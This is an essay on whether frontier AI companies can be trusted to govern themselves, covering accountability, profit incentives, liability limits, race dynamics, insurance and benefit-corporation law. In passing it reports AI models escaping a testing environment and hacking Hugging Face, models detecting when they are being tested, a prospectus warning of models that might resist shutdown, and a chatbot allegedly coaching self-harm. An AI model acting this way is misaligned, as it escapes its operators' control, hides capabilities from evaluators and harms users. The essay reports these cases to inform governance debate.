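# Can AI Companies Be Relied On to Govern Themselves? Profit, Corporate Purpose and Voluntary Safety Commitments

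## What AI companies have promised, and what holding them responsible means

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Their models are general-purpose. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, and as an "agent" it can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some governments have begun to regulate these companies, but in most matters of safety each company still decides how to test a model, how much risk to accept before release and how much to tell the public. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and called the companies' voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most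 capable systems.

Two kinds of catastrophe dominate the discussion. One is misuse, in which people use a model to build a weapon or attack computer systems. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Mythos could find, on its own, security flaws in every major operating system and web browser that the software makers did not know about, according to Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, writing in Persuasion (2026).

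The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct it. In a small-scale example in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the evidence is stronger for some risks than for others, but that model evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments all point to rising pressure.

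Much of the cost of such a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from the company, and so would not appear in its accounts. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. In a 2024 interview with Time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the market handles many things very well, but he listed the risks of autonomous models and questions of national security among the externalities.

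The companies have responded with several kinds of promises. Some have written a public purpose into their legal form. Anthropic, for example, is a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside investors' returns. Its stated aim is that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". Some companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that no law obliges them to make. Others have published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, when most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

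An incident report is a notice to a public authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped its limits. In a 2024 talk, former OpenAI director Helen Toner compared such reporting to what follows a plane crash. OODA Loop summarised the talk in *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*.

### Three senses of responsibility

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI companies should be responsible for the risks they create, but they agree less than they appear to, because "responsible" has at least three senses.

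In the first sense, being responsible means having the job of preventing harm. AI executives used the word this way in the pledge they signed with President Trump in September 2026, which Tom's Hardware quotes: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The sentence does not specify what happens if a company does this badly.

In the second sense, being responsible means having to answer to someone who can demand reasons. Rost takes three conditions for this kind of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens: others must be able to observe the conduct (information), a competent body must be able to require a justification for it (debate), and that body must be able to impose consequences if the justification is poor (judgment). A company that publishes a great deal about its tests, but that nobody can question or penalise, meets only the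 information condition.

The third sense of responsibility is having to pay when harm occurs. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed fears of runaway AI as a "distraction" but said laboratories should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents do. Guirado wants much more regulation than Huang does, but her argument in Persuasion also relies on making companies pay for harm. She argues that cars have seatbelts and airbags because manufacturers knew they would pay for cutting corners, and because insurers and legislators pushed them.

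The three are easy to tell apart in ordinary life. A night watchman has the job of preventing theft and answers to an employer, but seldom pays for what thieves take. An insurer pays for fire damage even though preventing the fire was not its job.

A simple case shows the differences clearly. Suppose a company finishes training a model and finds in its own tests that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. The executives might hold it back for six months, or they might judge the risk tolerable and release it the next morning. Either way, they publish nothing about the tests and don't explain their decision to any authority.

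In the first sense, the company has the job in both versions and may be doing it well in both. The delay may be prudent, and the release may also be right if the danger is smaller than the tests suggested. But outsiders cannot tell whether either decision is right. They cannot take the delay as a sign of caution, since the company may be short of computing power or waiting for a better moment to launch while its own staff use the model every day.

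By the second sense, the company fails in both versions, even if its decision was correct. Outsiders cannot ask for the reasons behind a decision they do not know about, let alone penalise it. The company's directors may have asked hard questions, which has some value, but they are part of the company whose conduct is at issue.

If the company delays and nothing happens, it owes nothing, even though the owners of vulnerable networks have lost six months in which they might have repaired them. If it releases the model and harm follows, it pays only if the victims trace the harm to the model, which its silence makes harder, and a court or settlement requires it to pay.

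Real companies have usually said more than this. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before the planned launch. Its head of safety systems said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). This explanation provides information, but it does not show whether any outside body could have demanded it or overruled a decision to launch.

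Anthropic likewise told the public about Mythos, and brought in Amazon, Apple, Cisco and others to help repair the flaws. Guirado complains in Persuasion that the company made these decisions alone and told policymakers afterwards, without independent evaluation or advance notice to a regulator. Someone could think Anthropic chose well and still accept this complaint, because it concerns the second sense of responsibility, not the first.

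The problem extends beyond executives chasing a launch, because directors who put safety first can also exercise power without giving reasons. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the directors said little more than that he had not been candid enough with them. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* treats this as a failure of accountability in its own right, because four people made a decision of great public consequence and explained it only vaguely.

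### Self-governance, self-regulation and external oversight

A second set of distinctions concerns who writes the rules and who can change them. Self-governance means that a company sets and applies its own rules and can change them. Self-regulation means that an industry sets rules and applies them to its members through a common body. External oversight means checks by a government, court or other body that the company cannot dismiss or overrule.

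Public debate conflates companies policing themselves with companies policing each other. On one afternoon in September 2026, Trump told reporters both that AI companies were "going to police themselves" (The Korea Times, *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, 2026) and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Musk distinguished the two more clearly, saying that the executives had agreed to grade each other's homework, which was "a lot better" than each grading only its own. Toner had used the same image in her 2024 talk to argue for "AI auditors" who would scrutinise the companies' work, as OODA Loop reported. She also wanted the companies to be required to share information about their systems' capabilities and risks.

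Whether an auditor provides external oversight depends on who can dismiss the auditor. A firm that the company chooses, pays and can replace brings expertise and an outside perspective, but the arrangement is still self-governance because the company remains in charge. If a law requires the audit and the findings go to a regulator with the power to act on them, the company no longer has the final say.

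Many arrangements mix self-governance with legal obligation. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write their own safety framework, publish it and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must also send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. This seems to cover part of the silent case above, where a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it. The law also protects employees who report a substantial danger to the authorities, so information can still reach them when executives say nothing. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office and are exempt from public records requests. Here the company is accountable to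 a public body and not directly to the public, which is compatible with Bovens's conditions as long as that body can question and penalise the company.

### The argument for relying on companies

The case for leaving the main work of safety to the companies themselves rests on five premises:

1. They know most and act fastest.
2. Profit or purpose gives them sufficient reason to prevent catastrophe.
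3. Their promises hold when they become costly.
4. Failures come to light and are corrected.
5. No available alternative does better.

The first premise is about ability. The people who trained a model have the model, the test results and the means to switch it off. They can also act faster than governments, since an executive can cancel a launch in an afternoon and a legislature may need years to pass a law. Speed matters more in a field that changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

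The second premise is about motive, and it can be supported on commercial grounds or on grounds of purpose. Trump made the commercial argument about the executives in remarks that Scribner and colleagues reported: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." The argument from purpose is that a company whose founders and charter commit it to the public good may hold back even when doing so is unprofitable. Every company has some reason to avoid a disaster, but a "sufficient" reason, which the premise requires, must be strong enough to outweigh the gains from moving faster. Those gains are real. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told Time that there is a "very clear economic advantage" to time in the market with the best model, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension".

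A company can have good motives and still break its promises, so the argument needs a separate premise about promises. A promise to delay a dangerous model is easy to keep while the company has no such model, but much harder when a rival is about to launch and investors are waiting. Defenders of the companies can point to OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra just before its developer conference, though a single decision cannot show how often companies would do the same.

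The fourth premise allows for companies to make mistakes, so the argument needs a process for finding and fixing them, including those a company would rather not publish or has not noticed. Bengio and colleagues found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The last premise compares companies with regulators, so its defenders can think poorly of the companies and still believe that regulators would know less, move more slowly or do more damage. In NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, gave a reason for leaving companies some latitude, saying that innovation includes work on making models safer and more secure, as well as more capable. If he is right,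 a clumsy rule could hold back safety work along with new capabilities.

Two conclusions can follow: a strong one, that self-governance should be the main safeguard against catastrophe, and a weak one, that any adequate arrangement must include self-governance.

As the argument stands, its strong conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated the five as independent, would give the whole set only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not independent, because a company with a powerful reason to prevent catastrophe is also more likely to keep its promises. The proper figure would therefore be somewhat higher, but the five premises together are still less likely to be true than any one of them alone. A defender can also concede the premises about motives, promises and disclosure and rely only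 on the comparison. That changes the claim from "companies are reliable" to "everyone else is worse", and most of the relevant evidence is then about governments.

The weak conclusion follows from little more than the first premise. If the people inside a company see a problem first and can act on it first, then regulators have to rely on their care and competence, even if the law is very strict. Evidence for one conclusion therefore often has little bearing on the other. For example, companies run tests that nobody else can run, which supports the weak conclusion but leaves the strong one open. A broken promise is evidence against only the strong conclusion.

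### The dispute in 2026

The strong conclusion has powerful supporters. After lunch with the leaders of the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026, Trump told reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). The same day he promised that the US government would not limit AI development. Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had already played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

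Toner and Tasha McCauley reached the opposite view from inside a company. Both voted to dismiss Altman as members of OpenAI's board, and both lost their seats after he returned five days later. In a 2024 article for *The Economist*, which Time quotes, they praised the "genuine efforts" of people in the private sector to guide AI responsibly. But without external oversight, they wrote, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", even with the best of intentions and especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives. They wrote that governments "must play an active role". In the terms used here, most of what they had seen at OpenAI was self-governance, with a board trying to hold its own company to its mission. They object to the strong conclusion, but their praise for private efforts is consistent with the weak one.

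Between these positions are people who want both company rules and law, but differ over what the law is for. The accord that Trump and the executives signed that day left room for a cautious approach, in which companies act first and over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as quoted by NPR. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told Time in 2024 that Anthropic seemed to have done a good job on its corporate structure, but that no such structure is adequate for governing AI and governments must issue binding regulations. The cautious approach would mostly make compulsory what companies had already agreed to do, while Colson's would let legislators impose limits that companies would not have chosen.

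## The profit motive as a reason for caution

The commercial half of the second premise depends on the owners' wish to avoid a costly disaster, not on an executive's conscience. Whether that wish is enough to make a company cautious depends on how much of the damage the company would bear and what it would lose by being careful.

### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of profit as a company's aim. Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that executives are employees of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. If an executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires, the money comes from shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman thought this amounted to taxing these people and deciding how to spend the money, which are jobs for an elected government.

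Friedman's argument does not support self-governance, because he held that companies should seek profit only "within the rules of the game", by which he meant law, ethical custom, and competition without deception or fraud. He assumed that someone else makes those rules. He considered the objection that business should step in when problems are too urgent to wait for politics, but rejected it as a way for its supporters to get by undemocratic means what they had failed to win democratically. On this view, an AI executive who sacrifices profit for public safety acts as an unelected legislator. The same charge seems to apply to an executive who decides how much danger the public should accept. A follower of Friedman who worries about AI catastrophe should therefore want someone other than the companies to set the limits.

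Friedman also assumed that most owners want only money from a company. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they own to do the same. Friedman argued that the company should instead pay out its profits and let shareholders support causes themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this when money can undo the harm later, but often it cannot. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines, where giving the profits to gun-control campaigns might achieve less than not selling the magazines. Releasing a dangerous AI model looks like another such case, since shareholders cannot use their dividends to reverse the release.

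In their model, each shareholder gives harm to other people a weight between zero and one. The shareholder votes for the safer option if the harm it avoids, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the profit it gives up. Suppose a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or earn $100 cleanly. Only shareholders who count other people's losses at more than five-sixths of their own would vote for the clean option. When the harm is very large compared with the profit given up, a much smaller weight is enough.

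Shareholders with such preferences may still own a company that ignores them. A bidder who cares only about money can offer a little more than the clean company is worth, take it over and make it dirty. Each small shareholder sells, knowing that their decision alone will not determine the outcome. No bidder has a financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They think that changes in takeover law have weakened it, but that it persists because many boards wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

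Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, with shareholders sometimes favouring steps that may lower a company's market value. The remedy is less useful where founders keep most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic.

### How safety can pay

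Even owners who care only about money have reasons to pay for some safety. The most direct is that customers avoid products that fail. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of "hallucination", in which a model presents something false as fact. Such errors slow the adoption of AI in finance and other high-stakes work, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Customers do seem to hold back for this reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, cites a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions.

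Rare disasters are different because a company that halves a 1% chance of catastrophe has nothing to show its customers, who would probably have seen no catastrophe either way. Customers also cannot inspect a model's safety for themselves, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers can wait to see which products fail, but this works poorly if the first failure is irreversible.

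Reputation has the same weakness, and AI companies also share a reputation. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's standing, so careful companies would bear part of the harm caused by a careless one. Executives may also discount a threat to their reputation until it is too late. Hart and Zingales mention Martin Shkreli, whose company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. He could have defended a lower price to shareholders on the grounds that raising it would bring disastrous publicity, as it did.

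Companies also compete for staff. Askell and colleagues observed that technology workers had already shown they cared about the social effects of what they build. AI researchers have unusual bargaining power, because their knowledge makes up much of a young company's value and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. In November 2023, as Trout recounts, more than 700 OpenAI employees used that power to restore Sam Altman as chief executive by threatening to leave unless the board that had dismissed him resigned. Staff pressure can therefore change a company's course in days, but this episode gives no reason to expect that it will usually favour caution.

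### Lawsuits, insurance and investors

The law can make harm expensive even when customers do not notice it. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit. Arizona argues in its complaint that commercial priorities overshadowed safety and drew the company away from its original mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

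The states want civil penalties, damages, changes to the product and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, Geo News reported in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Recovering those profits would directly address the profit motive, because OpenAI would lose what it gained as well as paying penalties. OpenAI says that it has introduced protections for different ages, that no system is perfect and that it will keep improving its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of suppressing internal safety warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

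These cases show that existing law can be used against AI companies. The eight attorneys general "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules", as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) put it in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. But the cases mostly concern harms to people who used the product, where consumer-protection law is strongest, and they were filed after the alleged injuries. Part of the case against OpenAI is that it exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, so a cautious lawyer might also advise other companies to promise less.

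Some lawsuits do concern catastrophic risks. The states' demands include a limit on models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. California has since sued over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nonprofit groups have also sued Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, claiming that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to a summary on CBS News. In cases like these, a court might stop a company before the harm occurs. Until one does, the commercial threat is mainly damages and penalties after the harm has occurred.

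Insurers can make companies pay now for the risk of a future lawsuit. They can charge careless companies more, inspect their practices or refuse to cover them. The insurance industry does not yet do much of this for AI. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk is "silent coverage", which falls under policies written for other purposes, so insurers have not priced it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to reduce silent coverage by excluding AI from their policies. An exclusion gives a business some reason to take care, since it now bears the loss itself, but it also means that no insurer checks its precautions.

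Investors are the last commercial source of pressure for safety. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published by The Korea Times, that stock-market listings could improve safety. In her view, ordinary people whose savings and pensions depend on an AI company's share price will have a financial reason to demand good controls and honest disclosure. Zhang also uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model. The United States adopted it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers to assess their internal financial controls and, at many listed companies, an independent auditor to check them. Zhang would extend these requirements to the controls that matter most for AI safety.

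Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its preparations provide some early evidence for the disclosure part of the argument. Its draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown, as Reuters reported and an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams recounts. The article draws the opposite conclusion from Zhang's, arguing that such warnings may protect the company from shareholders' complaints that they were not told, but do nothing for a public that never agreed to the risk. The company had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, so a pause would leave it paying for machines that earned less. Tens of millions of households whose pension funds held the shares would then have a reason to oppose any slowdown.

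Both writers may be right, but about different safety measures. Shareholders gain from inexpensive controls that prevent an embarrassing accident, and Zhang notes that miscommunication and badly configured test environments caused several of Anthropic's safety failures. But shareholders lose from a long delay that mainly benefits people who own no shares. The compulsory safety audit, the stronger half of Zhang's proposal, would also need a new rule written by someone other than the company.

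### The limit on what a company can lose

All of these channels weaken when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Liability law is supposed to correct this by making the company pay, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that it often cannot, because the damage can exceed what the company owns. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, so has no more reason to avoid that accident than one that does $30,000 of damage. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full amount "judgment-proof". Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

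The model needs only a few quantities. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. Society does best when the company chooses the level of care that minimises

*x + p(x) × H*

But a company that cares only about its own money, and is liable for any accident it causes, minimises

*x + p(x) × min(H, A)*

where min(*H, A*) means the smaller of the two. If the harm is smaller than the company's assets, the two expressions are the same and self-interest gives the right answer. Above that point, further harm makes no difference to the company.

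A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. A company worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Delaying the release for more testing would cost $20 billion and cut the chance to 0.5%. The delay is worth $50 billion to society (0.5% of $10 trillion), well above its cost. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so the delay is worth only $5 billion to the company (0.5% of $1 trillion). It therefore releases the model on time, even if it knows the risk exactly and expects the courts to take everything it has.

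President Trump's remark that the executives will be careful because "their companies are at stake" is therefore true, but the shareholders can lose no more than the company. In this example, the profit motive gives the company a reason to take any equally effective precaution that costs less than $5 billion, which could cover a great deal of testing. It fails for precautions that cost between $5 billion and $50 billion. The company would need assets of more than $4 trillion for this delay to pay for itself.

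The calculation also depends on the legal rule. It assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that this gives a stronger incentive to take care, because enough care removes the liability altogether. If a court would treat the delay as proper care, delaying would save the company its whole expected liability of $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). That is twice the saving under strict liability, but still only half of what the delay would cost.

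Economists have found exceptions to Shavell's result. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which a judgment-proof party is too careful. This can happen, for example, because victims cannot later claim money the party has spent on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for it. The effect is tiny for the company above. It had at most a 1% chance of losing the $20 billion anyway, so the discount is at most $200 million.

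Trout objects more broadly that the model is too simple. It includes only a company's present assets and leaves out future profits, the privileges a company might lose in bankruptcy, and everything its managers value besides money. To test how far the problem applies to AI companies, he asks which of them could survive a $20 billion liability. Using 2025 figures, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several start-ups might not. He does not think Altman or Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, so he looks for the main problem elsewhere.

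His figures quickly went out of date. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and before its listing it was expected to be worth close to $2 trillion. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and he did not estimate how bad a catastrophe might be. A company that can pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a loss 500 times as large. A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of that value is expected profits, software and the skills of employees who can leave.

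The point about managers' other motives is harder to dismiss. A large enough disaster would hurt executives, their families and their customers. Askell and colleagues note that a company will therefore take some account of a widespread failure, though perhaps not enough. Concern for strangers also changes the example considerably. The delay costs the company $15 billion after subtracting its own $5 billion benefit, and spares other people $45 billion in expected losses. Under Hart and Zingales's rule, a shareholder who weighted those losses just over a third as heavily as their own would vote to delay. But that shareholder would be acting from conscience, which the commercial argument was not supposed to depend on.

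### When a rival does not wait

Now suppose the company has a rival with a similar model. If it delays alone, the rival releases first and many of the same customers run the same risks with the rival's product, so the total risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%. That reduction is worth $10 billion to society, while the delay still costs $20 billion. Even a company that cared about strangers as much as about its own shareholders would not delay by itself. If both companies delayed, the risk would fall to 0.5%, a benefit of $50 billion for a joint cost of $40 billion. Two public-spirited companies would therefore want to delay together. The joint cost might be lower than $40 billion, because part of what a company loses by waiting alone is business that goes to its rival.

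*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of such a race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also varies the teams' "enmity", or how much they dislike losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

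In the model, when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of *μ/(en)*, up to a maximum of one, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is the top of the range of possible capabilities. With *μ* set at one, two teams at full enmity choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams at full enmity, it is 80%. If there are two teams and they halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

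In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. This suggests that openness does not always help, but the information here concerns how close each team is to winning. The model does not cover what would happen if teams could verify each other's precautions and make agreements on that basis.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one prize and one winner, and it ties the risk of disaster directly to the effort a team spends on safety. It is useful mainly because it has no judgment-proof problem, since a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it. At full enmity, teams still risk one because losing the race is just as bad for them. Competition can therefore make companies reckless even when they have everything to lose.

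Askell and colleagues treat the race as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful but each gains by cutting corners. They list five conditions that make cooperation easier: companies trust one another, gain a lot from mutual caution, lose a lot from mutual recklessness, lose little if a rival breaks its word, and gain little by breaking their own. The last two are hard to meet when a company can use a six-month head start to take most of the market.

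They also offer the main reply to race models, that being first may not be worth so much. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about the market and the law. Some studies find that late entrants often do better. If that holds for AI, a company loses less by delaying and has less reason to cut corners. They therefore present their own analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Hart and Zingales add that competition does not always discourage good behaviour. If it has already removed the profit from the harmful option, shareholders give up little by refusing it. But they also describe a case closer to AI, in which the cleaner company loses its market to a rival that does more damage. They leave open whether it is then acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

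The evidence from AI companies suggests that racing distorts what they work on. Trout argues that start-ups that spend far more than they earn have more reason to fear falling behind than a rare lawsuit, because losing investors' confidence could ruin them much sooner. Safety research may also help competitors who did not pay for it. He cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% said that safety research deserved more priority than it was getting. The survey measures opinion and does not show what any company would do without rivals.

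Drug companies race to market too, yet they do not generally compete by making their medicines less safe. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make safety failures costly for everyone in that industry. The comparison supports Friedman's view that the pursuit of profit works well within rules, and it suggests that AI companies could race safely if they faced similar rules.

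### Making companies pay for catastrophe

Liability has an advantage over public spirit when there is a rival. Suppose each of the two companies accounts for half of the 1% risk. If one delays, the chance that its own model causes the disaster falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, while the rival's rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. A public-spirited company would count both changes, which together reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. A company that had to pay in full for its own disasters would count only the fall in its own risk. It would save $30 billion in expected damages, so it would choose to delay at a cost of $20 billion, and its rival would have the same reason to wait. But if each company had only $1 trillion to lose, it would save just $3 billion. Full liability could solve both problems if the companies could pay.

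Shavell considered several solutions to this problem. A law could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, though that would exclude some companies that could afford the expected cost of their accidents but not the worst case. Regulators could impose precautions directly, if they knew enough to choose the right ones. The threat of prison could deter executives whom the threat of bankruptcy does not. The law could also require companies to buy insurance, the option that has attracted the most attention in recent work on AI.

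When insurance is voluntary, judgment-proof companies buy too little of it. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Mandatory insurance removes the choice to underinsure. If insurance for the whole $10 trillion existed, a fair premium would be $100 billion at a 1% risk and $50 billion at 0.5%. The delay would save the company $50 billion, so even a company interested only in profit would wait.

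No such policy exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring a risk, and an AI catastrophe may have no clear upper limit. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. With $20 billion of cover, the delay in the example would cut a fair premium from $200 million to $100 million, which is too small a saving to persuade a company to spend $20 billion on the delay.

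Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore relies less on the price of a policy than on its conditions. He proposes that the law require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could fund safety research and refuse to cover developers that didn't meet its standards. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual for the largest risks, along with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

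Insurance can worsen the carelessness it is meant to reduce, because a company with cover has less to lose from an accident. Shavell showed that compulsory full insurance can remove the incentive for care entirely if the insurer cannot observe what the company does. AI companies are difficult to monitor in this way, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Insurers also rely on old claims, while Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. They propose relying on tests of current models instead. Trout also cites critics who say that competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, which is one reason he prefers a single specialised insurer.

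An insurer with $20 billion at stake also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. Trout replies that the same precautions often guard against both, so an insurer that prevents smaller catastrophes will also prevent some of the larger ones. For losses beyond any private insurer, he suggests that the government could in effect tax risk by charging developers a premium based on the danger they create and spending the money on safety. Companies could then pursue profit and still have reason to delay, if the government could estimate the risk well enough to set the premium.

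## What benefit-corporation law requires of directors

In the earlier example, delaying a risky model would cost a company's shareholders a net $15 billion and spare everyone else $45 billion in expected losses, so the company would need a motive other than profit to wait. The obvious one is the public purpose that some companies have written into their charters. Anthropic's purpose clause commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. OpenAI's clause commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Both companies are public benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated.

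### How the form differs from its neighbours

Directors of any Delaware company owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. In an ordinary company they must use their powers for the shareholders' financial benefit, and may treat workers, customers or the public well only as a means to that end. But courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that managers who care about safety therefore already have significant leeway. An ordinary board could delay a model's release and explain that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation. Benefit-corporation status matters more when a board openly gives up money for the sake of outsiders, or when it sells the company.

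A nonprofit has no shareholders and must put any surplus back into its mission. This avoids conflict with investors, but it also means a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and found that donations would not pay for its research. A benefit corporation can sell shares and pay dividends, with no limit on its profits.

A "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, a Philadelphia nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices. Delaware does not require a benefit corporation to get this certification, or any other independent audit of whether it pursues its mission.

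### Delaware's statute

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations is eight short sections long. Section 362 requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost any good cause qualifies, including artistic, religious, scientific and technological ones, as long as it benefits someone other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. For example, the glasses maker Warby Parker promotes eye health.

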